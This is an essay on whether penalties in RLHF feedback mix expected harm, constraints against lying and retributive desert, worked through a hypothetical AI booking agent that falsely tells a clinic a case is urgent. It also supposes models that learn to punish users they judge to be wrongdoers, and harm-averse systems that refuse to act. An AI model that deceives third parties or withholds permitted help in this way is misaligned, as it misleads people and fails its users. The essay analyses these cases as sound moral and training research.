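# Separating retribution from moral constraints in human feedback used to train AI

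## What a penalty in human feedback can express

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Human raters score what a system does, or say which of two outputs they prefer, and training makes the system more likely to produce the outputs that raters favour. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, as with tact or honesty in a chatbot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as the core around which today's broader training methods grew.

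Raters sometimes penalise behaviour that did no harm, such as a harmless lie told by an AI agent. A penalty here means any negative judgment in feedback, whether a low score, a lost comparison or a violation label. Penalising a harmless lie may express the rater's view that lying is forbidden regardless of its consequences. It may also express a feeling that liars deserve punishment. The training data usually record the penalty without the reason. A developer who wants a model to keep the rule against lying, without also learning to favour punishment, has to tell these two motives apart. Few works address that problem directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from moral psychology, philosophy and research on reward learning.

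### From a judgment to a change in behaviour

Casper and colleagues break RLHF into three steps. Developers first sample outputs from an existing model and collect human feedback on them. They then fit a reward model that predicts the human judgments and can score outputs no person has seen. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model's parameters so that its outputs score higher on average, usually with an extra term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

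Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, separate evaluative feedback, where a person judges a single decision, from preferences, where a person watches two behaviours and picks one. According to Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, almost everyone training language models uses pairwise choices, reduced to one "chosen" and one "rejected" output, and keeps the ratings separately. The "chosen" and "rejected" labels don't record how strongly the rater felt.

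To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert's chapter *Reward Modeling* derives it in two moves. Suppose every output has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing through by the first term, gives

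P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives about 0.88, and 5 points about 0.993. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This raises the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's, with the largest adjustments where the current scores rank the pair in the wrong order.

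The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A uniformly harsh rater therefore provides the same training signal as a lenient one with the same rankings. The scale also has no natural zero, so no score separates responses that are merely worse from those that are forbidden.

A rater's score combines everything the rater cared about into one number. Lambert lists honesty, harmlessness and tone among the things that go into it, along with the rater's own psychology and culture. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between raters of 63% to 77% in well-known projects and note that current techniques model the differences as noise. If one rater marks down a lie because of the risk it created and another does so out of indignation, the standard model can only treat the discrepancy as random error. Violation labels have the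 same problem, because raters can only pick from the options on the form. If the form offers only "acceptable" and "violation", a rater who thinks a response is wrong but nothing to get angry about has to pick one of them.

Leike and colleagues, who set out the reward-modelling programme in 2018, presented its neutrality as a strength. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes their claim that, given enough feedback, the approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". This neutrality also means that a reward model will fit vindictive feedback as readily as any other.

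### Harm, constraint and desert

A rater who gives a consequence-tracking penalty marks an output down because that kind of behaviour tends to cause harm and a low score will make it rarer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* describes the corresponding view of criminal punishment, which justifies punishment as a means to some valuable end, typically reducing crime by deterring, incapacitating or reforming offenders. On this view, there is no reason to impose a penalty that prevents nothing.

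A deontic constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to others that holds even when breaking it would produce better results. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the word "constraints" for restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good. Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute, while others allow exceptions to avert a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the familiar versions as forbidding one wrongful act even where it would prevent several acts of the same kind by other people. Many of these duties are owed to a particular person, which explains why someone who is deceived, or used without consent, has standing to complain. A rater who applies a constraint is making a wrongness judgment, which is about whether the act was permissible and not about how much blame whoever did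 it should get.

Desert is what a wrongdoer merits for a past act, whether or not giving it does any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) isolates the idea with a thought experiment. A convicted rapist has become physically unable to offend again, and a judge could secretly send him to a pleasant tropical island while the public watches staged footage of him in prison. This sentence would deter others and keep the public safe, yet many people feel that it would be unjust because he deserves worse. A retributive penalty is the part of a penalty that a rater gives because the act merits it, rather than to guide conduct or prevent harm.

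Desert is easy to confuse with related ideas. Revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, but on Robert Nozick's account retribution need not involve that pleasure. Punishment combines censure, which expresses condemnation, with hard treatment, which imposes a burden, and a rater may intend a low score only as censure. Some theorists use desert only as a limit, holding that nobody may suffer more than they deserve, and not as a reason to punish. A rater who objects that an agent was needlessly harsh to a blameless user is appealing to that limit, and the objection does not express a wish to see anyone suffer.

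These notions differ in their logic as well as their content. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) separates good and bad, which come in degrees, from right and wrong, which do not, and treats the fittingness of a response to its situation as a further category. Harm belongs with good and bad, and a breached constraint with right and wrong. Desert is arguably closest to fittingness, since it concerns what response a wrong calls for. Reinforcement learning represents all of them as a reward that is below zero or lower than the reward for some alternative.

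### A lie to a clinic

Suppose that a patient asks an AI agent to book a medical appointment. The next ordinary slot is weeks away. The agent tells the clinic that the case is urgent, which is false, and gets a slot for the following morning. A rater reads the transcript and scores it −9, on a scale where an honest booking scores 0. Suppose further that the rater's reasons divide up as follows:

- −2 for expected harm, chiefly the chance that a sicker patient has to wait
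- −3 for the breach of honesty towards the clinic
- −4 for desert, because an agent that cheats its way up a queue ought to suffer for it

These numbers are invented. No study has split raters' penalties in this way, and real motives may not combine by simple addition. But a rater who cared only about harm, and rated the harm very high, would also enter −9, so the total alone tells us little about the motives behind it.

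Changing the story changes the parts differently.

| Variant | Expected harm | Breach of honesty | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes to harm | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| The lie displaces another patient | −2 if the agent had no way to foresee it, larger otherwise | −3 | Larger, for raters who think results affect what a wrongdoer merits |
| The agent has lied before | Larger, if the record points to more lies | −3 | Larger |
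| The agent admits the lie | Smaller, if the clinic can still reassign the slot | −3 | Smaller, for raters who give credit for remorse |

The breach stays at −3 because the agent makes the same false statement to the same clinic each time. The other two parts often change together, so it is hard to separate them using scores alone. If the agent knew only what it knew in the harmless case, a harsher score for the same choice when a patient is displaced may be outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

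When the lie is compared with an honest booking, the desert component barely changes how likely the rater is to prefer the honest output. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that probability is σ(9), about 0.9999, with the desert component and σ(5), about 0.993, without it.

But the desert component can reverse what the model learns when the lie is compared with a different failure. If the alternative is an agent that books nothing and leaves the patient without care, the rater scores it at −7, all for harm. With the four-point penalty for desert included, the lie scores −9 and wins only about 12% of comparisons. Without that penalty, it scores −5 and wins about 88%.

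The reversal is not necessarily a mistake. A rater who holds an absolute constraint against lying would also reject the lie here, but a penalty of −3 doesn't express an absolute constraint, since 7 points of harm on the other side outweigh it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the general reason for not encoding norms as deductions from reward: when rewards have no upper bound, an agent might break a norm to obtain a very large one. In the clinic case, the desert component happened to strengthen a penalty that was otherwise too small to enforce the constraint, so a developer who simply deleted that component would get a model more willing to lie.

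### Why training cannot deliver a deserved penalty

A human court can impose a sentence purely because the offender deserves it. The sentence may also deter others, but a retributivist can regard that as a side effect, and the sentence would burden the offender even if it deterred no one. In RLHF, a penalty that had no effect on future behaviour would be only a recorded number. Developers use the rater's −4 to help fit a reward model, then use that model's scores to adjust the parameters that determine later outputs. By then the act that provoked the penalty is over, and the developers may have replaced the version of the model that committed it.

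The optimiser makes the same update for 4 points given for desert as for 4 points given for prevention, and that update changes what the model does next. This would be true even if low reward were itself hard treatment, something unpleasant that the model undergoes. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to doubt that it is. The essay argues that reward mechanically reinforces some of the computations inside a network over others, and that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake. If that is right, a low score does not deprive the model of something it was seeking.

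A retributive penalty acts as extra deterrence, beyond what concern for harm or honesty would justify. The agent might become overly cautious about anything resembling the punished act and hesitate to describe a case as urgent when it is. Leniency also becomes an incentive. If raters reduce the penalty for a lie by 2 points when the agent admits it, the reward model learns to score a lie followed by a confession above a lie alone, whatever the raters intended.

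Some retributive feeling has no effect on comparisons between outputs. If both outputs follow a transcript in which the agent lied, and the rater marks them down equally for that lie, the deductions cancel. The same deduction still lowers ratings of single outputs. Retributive feeling also affects comparisons when the earlier lie leads the rater to add a larger penalty to a new lie than to the honest alternative.

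### Two targets of retribution

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe research that treats punishing a machine as conditioning, for instance by deducting points. They expect the public to want a more human kind of punishment, which includes just deserts. In RLHF, a rater who is indignant at the model and wants this kind of punishment can only condition the model. Survey participants seem partly aware of this difficulty. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found that people wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that this would achieve retribution or deterrence.

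Retribution can also be directed at the people in the conversation. Suppose the patient had told the agent to falsely claim urgency, and the clinic found out and cancelled the slot. The patient now asks for an ordinary appointment. One output books it, while the other deliberately picks the latest available date to punish the patient for cheating. A rater who prefers the second output because the patient deserves it is expressing a view about desert. In this case training can transmit that view, because the punishment is part of the behaviour being reinforced. A model trained on enough such choices may learn to withhold help from users it classes as wrongdoers, or to help users hurt third parties who have wronged them.

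The same episode can make a rater angry at both the agent and the patient. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants assigned some blame to AI advisers as well as to the human decision-maker. A rater who reads that the patient proposed the lie and the agent told it could likewise want both punished. Anger at the agent makes the penalty for lying too large, while anger at the patient leads the rater to reward conduct they might never have endorsed as a general policy.

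A rater's preference for refusing a wrongdoer's request may reflect a moral constraint rather than a wish to punish. If the patient asks the agent to repeat the false claim of urgency, a rater may favour refusal because lying is wrong. If an output refuses to lie and also sends the patient to the back of the queue, a single vote for it does not show whether the rater was endorsing the constraint or the punishment.

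## Whether a penalty that ignores consequences is an error

A developer who could split the penalty for the clinic lie into its parts would still have to decide which ones to train on. Few people would object to the 2 points for expected harm. The 3 points for the breach of honesty are more contentious, because the rater would deduct them even if the lie could hurt nobody. One tradition in psychology and philosophy treats such judgments as mistakes. If this tradition is right, the developer should remove those 3 points along with the 4 for desert, and the harmless lie should score −2. Defenders of moral constraints think a model trained this way would lack something people had good reason to teach it.

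### Rules that outlive their purpose

The argument for removal starts with the claim in Baron's *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994) that people express norms to get others to follow them. Anyone asking which norms deserve this support has to set aside the norms they already hold, or they would be assuming the answer. Baron thinks this leaves only people's goals, both selfish and altruistic. We should therefore support whichever norms best achieve those goals, which means judging decisions only by their expected consequences.

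Baron's main example is vaccination. A girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease, and a vaccine that prevents it has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She has every reason to want other people to follow a norm that favours vaccinating her. When Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine this choice for their own child, most would accept the vaccine only if it brought the overall death rate well below 9 in 10,000. Among these reluctant participants, the highest overall death rate they would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000. Some said they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but less so for one from the disease. The reluctance largely disappeared when researchers presented the argument from the child's point of view.

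Baron's explanation is that people apply good rules too widely. Harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, so a rule that singles out harmful acts works well most of the time, but people also apply it where intention makes no difference. He compares this to students who learn that the area of a parallelogram is base times height and then use the formula on shapes it doesn't fit. Unlike the students, who easily give up the formula once someone corrects them, people become committed to their moral rules. Baron explains retribution the same way, as a rule of deterrence that people apply even where a penalty can't deter anyone.

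On this account, people learn a flat rule against lying because lies usually hurt someone. If a rater has already counted the expected harm of the clinic lie, the rule no longer serves a purpose when the rater deducts 3 more points because it was a lie.

Baron's own test might still support a larger penalty than −2. The test is about which norm to endorse, and a rating in RLHF is closer to endorsing a norm than to judging a single act, since it affects how the model behaves in many later conversations. If booking agents routinely made false claims of urgency, clinics would stop believing them and lose a way of seeing the sickest patients first. A policy of lying could contribute a great deal to that loss, even though one lie contributes almost nothing. Baron also counts people's non-moral desires among their goals, and many people dislike being deceived. A consequentialist developer could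 keep some or all of the 3 points for these reasons, but would have to give them up if the policy of lying turned out to be harmless too and nobody minded it.

A deontologist will object to the earlier claim that only goals remain once we set our norms aside. The receptionist who believed the agent's lie has a complaint against the agent, and a deontologist regards that complaint as a reason to endorse a norm against deception, even if the lie frustrated no one's goals. If we exclude all such reasons at the outset, only consequentialist norms can pass the test.

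Baron accepts that data alone cannot show whether ignoring consequences is an error. In one of his studies, 48% of the people who would vote against a 100% petrol tax thought that the tax would do more good than harm. Most of this group said they opposed it because it was unfair, and many said it would harm some people. Because they knew what they were doing and could give reasons for it, Baron needs an independent normative theory before he can call their votes mistaken. Likewise, a developer's statistical checks on the ratings may reveal inconsistency or carelessness, but they can't show that a rater who consistently penalises harmless lies is wrong to do so.

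### Moral alarms

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene offers a debunking argument, which holds that a moral intuition is unreliable because of how people came to have it. He defines deontological judgments by their typical conclusion, that an act is wrong despite its benefits, and claims that they come mainly from quick emotional reactions that work like an alarm. In his view, consequentialist judgments also involve feeling, but it works more like a currency, which people can weigh and trade.

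Greene's standard illustration compares two ways of stopping a runaway trolley from killing five people. Most people think it acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person, but not to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene attributes the difference to an evolved aversion to violence at close quarters. He adds that people readily invent reasons for reactions whose causes they don't know, and that theories of rights and duties are such inventions. Because he considers physical closeness morally irrelevant, he concludes that the intuition against pushing is unlikely to reflect any moral truth.

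Greene applies the same reasoning to the condemnation of harmless acts, and one of his examples resembles the clinic lie. Haidt, Koller and Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about a son who promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week and then doesn't, because he is busy. In each city, between 3% and 7% of adults of high socioeconomic status said someone should stop or punish him. Among adults of low status, the figure ranged from 20% in Philadelphia to 57% in Recife. Greene takes this as a sign that education and abstract habits of thought weaken the condemnation of harmless wrongs. Across all the study's scenarios, people's moral condemnation depended more on whether an act would bother them than on whether they thought it hurt anyone.

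Feelings can also lead people to judge an action wrong when there is nothing to condemn. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then had them read about a student representative who picked topics of broad interest for discussion. Many who read a version containing the word judged his behaviour somewhat wrong, and one explained that he seemed to be "up to something". A rater could deduct points from a harmless transcript in the same way and come up with a principle to justify it afterwards.

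The evidence for a general link between emotion and deontology is disputed. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Selim Berker points out that activity in the posterior cingulate, a brain region associated with emotion, predicted consequentialist answers to dilemmas like the footbridge. He also questions the response-time evidence. Greene's team had predicted that approving of the harmful act in such dilemmas would take longer because people would have to override an emotional response, and reported averages of 6.8 seconds to approve and 5.0 seconds to reject. But the team pooled answers across questions that differed in difficulty and in how many people approved. Berker argues that the data don't confirm the prediction if answers are first compared within each question. In notes replying to Berker, Greene calls this critique extremely misleading and complains that Berker relegates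 most of the relevant evidence to footnotes, including a study in which a demanding mental task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones.

Even if Greene is right about the psychology, his argument depends on a moral premise that brain scans can't establish, that whatever triggers the alarm is morally irrelevant. This is plausible for physical closeness. But an agent that lies on a booking form isn't physically close to anyone, so a debunker has to find some other irrelevant factor behind the rater's 3 points. The grave-visiting study shows that condemnation varies with social background, but not which group is right, so it doesn't provide that factor. Its case also differs from the booking lie, because the dead mother never learns of the broken promise, while the clinic's receptionist acts on what the agent said.

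Greene could appeal instead to the evolutionary origins of honesty, since he thinks people tend to speak honestly because cooperation helped their ancestors to reproduce. But he notes that people may love their own children more than other children for equally amoral reasons, and he asks whether they should stop. He leaves the question open in this essay and refers to other work, where he uses consequentialist principles to decide which parts of human nature to change. A defender of constraints can reply that this assumes consequentialism, the view in dispute.

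### One lie to prevent five

Suppose five other booking agents are about to make false claims of urgency, and our agent can stop them only by making one itself. A constraint against lying forbids that lie. Yet if lying is bad enough to forbid, it seems odd to require the option that leads to five lies rather than one. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and usually present it with killings rather than lies.

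Bruns (2021) argues in *The Paradox of Deontology* that the paradox contains two puzzles. The rationality paradox is that whatever makes an act wrong also seems to make fewer such acts preferable to more. A deontologist can escape it by saying that constraints serve some value other than reducing the number of wrongs. This reply leads to the value paradox, which is that it seems morally inappropriate to care about this other value when several people are about to suffer the harm in question.

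The most popular solution is agent-relative: each agent has a special responsibility for what it does itself. Bruns thinks this may answer the rationality paradox but not the value paradox, because the agent seems preoccupied with its own record while others suffer. He prefers an answer, developed from Frances Kamm's work, on which constraints express the inviolability of persons. If morality permitted killing one person to save five, nobody would have the status of someone whom others may not kill for that purpose. The five victims in the original case have that status even though their killers ignore it. Bruns concedes that this account faces its own version of the value paradox, since a critic can ask why status should matter more than what happens to people. The account also explains the constraint against murder better than a constraint against fibbing about an appointment, since the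 fib is at most a minor affront to the receptionist's status.

In reinforcement learning, how raters assign penalties determines how the agent resolves the paradox. Suppose the penalty for each lie is 3 points. If raters score the state of the world at the end of the task, the agent loses 3 points for telling one lie and 15 for letting the others go ahead, so training favours the lie. If raters score only the agent's own conduct, it loses 3 points for lying and none for refusing.

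This second method fails if the five later lies would be the agent's own. An agent that maximises its total reward over a long task would then lie now and lose 3 points rather than lose 15 later. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) cites several philosophers who accept the equivalent conclusion for people, holding that we have a duty to violate a few rights when this is necessary to prevent ourselves from violating more later. A developer who disagrees can't express the constraint as a fixed deduction that adds up over time. The system would have to exclude the lie from its options instead.

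### Limits that people set

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding of what rights are. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimising the total number of rights violations. He argued that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may use or sacrifice them for other ends without their consent. He added that there are only separate people with separate lives, so no larger social being gains when one person loses for another's benefit.

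Greene replies to this kind of appeal that consequentialists respect persons too, because they count everyone's well-being equally. But a person can have their interests counted and still have no say in how they are treated. The agent in the clinic case may have weighed the clinic's interests carefully before it lied, but it still used the clinic's triage system for its patient's purposes, on terms the clinic had not accepted. Nozick was mainly concerned with force, theft and fraud, and lying to get a slot is arguably a small fraud. On his view, the 3 points would then reflect a real wrong even if nobody ended up worse off.

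Contractualists judge acts by whether they can be justified to each person. T. M. Scanlon, in a formula that D'Alessandro quotes, counts an act as wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A clinic could reasonably reject a principle that lets agents claim urgency falsely whenever they judge that the lie will do no harm, since staff can't tell which claims are harmless and would have to leave triage to the agents. The patient can object that a strict rule means waiting for weeks, but so can everyone else in the queue. Contractualism therefore supports penalizing the harmless lie. It would not if the clinic had asked agents to tick "urgent" to fill cancelled slots, because then the agent would have deceived nobody.

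Much depends on which objections count as reasonable. D'Alessandro warns that an AI system certain of its own principles might dismiss human dissent as irrational. Raters could make a similar mistake if they imagined what the clinic would accept without knowing how clinics work.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach under ideal conditions. They understand a contract as an arrangement that leaves each party better off than its best alternative, and that nobody reached through deception, manipulation or coercion. One way to formalise the ideal is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the arrangement x with the largest product of gains,

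Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x),

where Δuᵢ(x) is what party i gains compared with no cooperation. Suppose that one arrangement gives a patient 4 units and the clinic nothing, while another gives each of them 2. A simple total ranks the two equally, at 4. The product is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, so an arrangement that leaves someone with no gain can't make up for it by benefiting someone else more.

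### Rules as stored experience

Consequentialists can also defend constraints. A rater who spends a minute or two on a transcript can't work out what would happen if booking agents lied whenever it seemed harmless, and a model in the middle of a conversation may not be able to either. A rule against lying may reflect what people have learned about such effects over a long time. So a rater who seems to ignore consequences may be responding to some that don't appear in the transcript.

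Baron agrees that crude rules may be good enough given the effort of improving them, and that people judging possible exceptions tend to favour themselves. But he thinks these points justify relying on a rule, not being very confident in it, and that important public decisions deserve a fuller analysis. He also doesn't think a norm must be good because it has lasted. Chauvinism, for example, could spread simply because chauvinist nations conquer others and impose their norms.

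Greene also accepts that automatic moral reactions are useful. On the website Edge, he compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient and usually work well, and a manual mode, which is slow but can handle new kinds of problem. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) summarises Greene's later position as the view that we should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar. The paper criticises this notion of unfamiliarity, and the clinic case shows why it can be hard to apply. Lying to get ahead in a queue is a familiar wrong, but a single system that could tell the same lie to thousands of clinics in a day is new, and rules that people learned from dealing with individual liars might understate the danger.

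Levine and colleagues describe following a rule as the way to approximate an ideal agreement that takes the least effort. They treat rules as cached results of earlier bargains, so a system can apply one without working out the bargain again. A system should switch to a more demanding method, such as simulating a negotiation between the parties, when the expected improvement justifies the extra effort.

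The researchers tested this idea on language models with 240 cases of the kind that AI agents might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule slightly benefited only the rule-breaker. In the 120 hard cases, it would have benefited everyone involved, and the person the rule protected would probably have agreed. Models prompted to follow rules used little computation but often got the hard cases wrong. Those prompted to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text. A prompt that let the model choose its method fell in between.

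The researchers wrote the cases themselves and defined the right answers by the contractualist ideal, so the experiment shows that models can follow the method but doesn't show that the method gives morally correct answers. They also only prompted the models and did not train them on feedback. The clinic lie resembles the easy cases, because it benefits only the agent's own side, and it would count as wrong under both the rule and a simulated negotiation.

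If rules are treated as stored experience, the 3-point penalty can be defended only as an estimate of harm. That defence would no longer apply if a trustworthy analysis showed that neither the lie nor a policy of such lies would do any damage. Nozick's defence would still apply, because the agent would still have deceived the clinic without its consent.

### Choosing constraints for an AI system

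These disagreements also appear in proposals for AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in line with human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the usual aim of satisfying people's combined preferences. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They also object that current methods treat judgments about a specific norm as preferences that take everything into account.

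The −9 for the clinic lie fits that description. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, the 3 points belong in the training signal if patients, clinics and others with a stake would agree that booking assistants must be honest with the people they deal with. They plausibly would. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a decisive argument. Two of them also worked on the resource-rational proposal.

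Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) defends constraints as safety measures, without assuming that they are morally correct. He argues that absolute prohibitions could stop a system from doing something terrible for a supposedly greater good, prevent it from experimenting with especially dangerous acts, and make it accept correction or shutdown. They would also protect people from a system with the wrong goals. Suppose developers see a one in a million chance that they would ever want their system to kill millions of people, and a one in a hundred chance that it is misaligned in a way that would make it want to. If the system turns out to want this, the explanation is about 10,000 times more likely to be misalignment than a situation in which the developers would want it too. A prohibition would therefore almost always block a mistake. This reasoning is much weaker for small lies, since it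 is easy to imagine lies that developers would want a system to tell.

A well-known problem with absolute prohibitions is that almost any act has some chance of causing a death, so a ban on every such chance would rule out driving to the supermarket. To solve this, Barrington proposes calculating the expected weight of an act's duty violations, rounding it to the nearest multiple of some number, and considering other benefits only to break ties. Suppose that misinforming a clinic has a weight of −3 and the system rounds to whole numbers. A claim the system knows to be false has an expected weight of −3, which no benefit to the patient can outweigh. A claim with a 10% chance of being false has an expected weight of −0.3, which rounds to 0, so the system may make it if the likely benefits are large enough.

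Under an ordinary reward, the harm of leaving the patient without care outweighs the 3-point penalty for dishonesty. But Barrington's agent would leave the patient without care rather than lie.

The rounding has an odd consequence, which Barrington accepts. Suppose a man who must never kill points a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing will kill her but save many others. If it isn't, firing will only frighten her. He should not fire if he knows the loaded chamber is in place, or if he knows it isn't. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he should fire for the chance of saving the others. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you ought to do something whether or not some fact holds, you ought to do it when you don't know whether it holds. Barrington replies that absolutists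 never agreed to judge acts by outcomes alone.

For training, Barrington suggests rewards that depend on the risk a system took as well as on the result. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the trainer should penalise the system for prescribing it "even when it works". A rater who marks down the harmless clinic lie is doing something similar, although a consequentialist who scores decisions by their expected results would also penalise a reckless prescription that turned out well. The rater and the consequentialist differ over whether a large enough benefit could ever justify the act. Barrington's other design separates a module that maximises reward from one that vetoes forbidden acts, which is one way to exclude a lie from the options instead of penalising it. He proposes both designs but reports no experiments with them.

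D'Alessandro doubts that deontological principles would make a powerful AI system safe. Many deontologists think the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits. Almost any life contains some suffering, so a system that gave harm enough extra weight might conclude that people should stop having children, and try to persuade them to stop. It might also conclude that it should do as little as possible, since ordinary actions affect which people come to exist and therefore which harms they suffer. Contractualism may not help, because nobody can consent to being born. Deontologists who refuse to add up harms across people face a different problem, because one of their proposals is to choose between groups with a weighted coin. In a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, the coin would give extinction one chance in three.

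A strong preference for avoiding harm would keep even an honest booking agent from doing its job. Suppose each appointment benefits the patient by 5 points and harms the next person in the queue by 1 point. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, booking scores −5 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent would never book anything.

A constraint against lying doesn't have this effect, because the agent can always book an ordinary slot or tell the patient that none is free. D'Alessandro's argument is about general moral theories in very capable systems, and he doesn't claim that moral training is pointless. He suggests that a theory with well-understood implications for speech could help engineers make chatbots less deceptive and manipulative. For that narrower purpose, the 3 points for dishonesty would be worth keeping.

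## Whether constraints can be kept while desert is rejected

A developer who keeps the 3 points for dishonesty may want to delete the 4 points for desert. One reason is that the urge to make wrongdoers suffer seems to come from anger and evolution, and people would feel it whether or not anyone deserved to suffer. But the same may be true of the feeling that lying is wrong. According to the parity objection, whatever discredits intuitions about desert also discredits intuitions about honesty and rights, so the developer should keep both parts of the penalty or delete both.

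Research on blame gives the objection some support. Jones and Kurzban report in *Intuitions of Punishment* that people agree closely on how to rank wrongs by blameworthiness, whether the wrongs involve physical harm, theft or deception in exchanges. They attribute this agreement partly to evolution. If natural selection shaped how people react to cheats, it plausibly shaped both the sense that cheating is wrong and the wish to get even. A developer can't then cite that origin as a reason to reject only one of them.

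### Wiegman's case against retribution

Greene's debunking argument faces an especially broad version of this problem. Evolution would presumably have made people think that pain is bad whether or not it is, so his reasoning threatens the value judgments consequentialists need as well as those they reject. In *The Evolution of Retribution*, Wiegman (2017) tries to avoid this by attacking only the claim that punishment has value apart from its consequences.

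Wiegman distinguishes two ways of valuing an action. A prospective process values it for the outcome the agent expects. A rat that presses a bar for food, for instance, presses less once it has eaten enough of that food. A non-prospective process attaches value to the action itself. Wiegman classes anger as non-prospective because it responds to what somebody has already done.

Wiegman's main illustration is an economic game that Fehr and Gächter ran with groups of four anonymous players. Each player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it in a group project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. A player who invested nothing while the others invested everything would end up with 44 units, and the others with 24 each. After six rounds, 58.9% of players were investing nothing. In another version, players could punish someone by spending 1 unit to take 3 from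 them, and by the sixth round 38.9% were investing everything. Players knew they would never meet the same people again, yet more than 80% punished someone at least once. They punished just as often in the last round, when it could no longer improve anyone's behaviour in the game. Wiegman treats this as modest evidence that anger leads people to punish even when they gain nothing by it, and that such punishment sustains cooperation.

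If anger evolved because it deterred free-riders, then people feel that punishment is worthwhile whatever its results only because it had useful results. Wiegman argues that this feeling could be evidence that punishment has a value independent of its consequences only if something connected the feeling to that value. The feeling can't create the value, because then the value would depend on deterrence. Where very few people are inclined to punish, for example, the inclination deters nobody, but a value independent of consequences ought to remain. The value doesn't explain the feeling either, since people would have evolved the feeling anyway. It is also hard to see how the conditions that make punishment a good deterrent could make it good in itself. Without some such connection, the feeling could match the truth only by coincidence.

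Wiegman compares this to a story in which Geppetto designs a cyborg boy, Pinocchio, and expects other boys to bully him. Geppetto gives Pinocchio an urge to resist bullies even when resisting makes things worse in the short run, because bullies will eventually learn to leave him alone. Pinocchio may come to believe that resistance has value whatever its consequences. If he finds out why he has the urge, he should give up that belief, though he may still have good reason to act on the urge.

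A developer could therefore accept Wiegman's argument and keep some of the 4 points as a deterrent. The right number would depend on how much deterrence the booking agent needs, and the rater's sense of what the agent deserves would be at best a rough guide to that number. The argument doesn't affect the 2 points for expected harm, because someone who thinks pain is bad isn't claiming that any action has value apart from its consequences. Wiegman also thinks biological goods such as survival could be part of moral goods such as flourishing.

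The 3 points for honesty don't depend on consequences, so they are less secure. Wiegman says his argument may extend to principles about lying and promises if the emotions behind them evolved in the same way. People can often gain in the short run by lying, so natural selection might have made them averse to lying as such. He describes an experiment by Cushman and colleagues that suggests people have a similar aversion to violence. Participants who acted out a shooting with a fake gun showed stronger physical signs of aversion than those who made similar harmless movements or watched someone else perform the same act. Nobody was going to get hurt, so they seemed to dislike the kind of action itself.

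But Wiegman insists on making the case for one emotion and one principle at a time, and he doubts that all moral emotions evolved this way. A defender of honesty might also reply that a constraint is about what is right and doesn't imply that honest acts have special value. That reply may eventually fail, because Wiegman's later work extends his argument from the claim that punishment is good in itself to the claim that it is right in itself, and someone could try the same extension against honesty.

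So Wiegman doesn't give the developer a principle that removes the 4 points and is certain to keep the 3. He does show that keeping the 3 points requires support from something other than an aversion to lying. The contractualist argument about triage might provide that support. Its premise that people should be able to justify their conduct to one another may also rest on intuition, but not on an intuition about lying.

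### Moore's defence of desert

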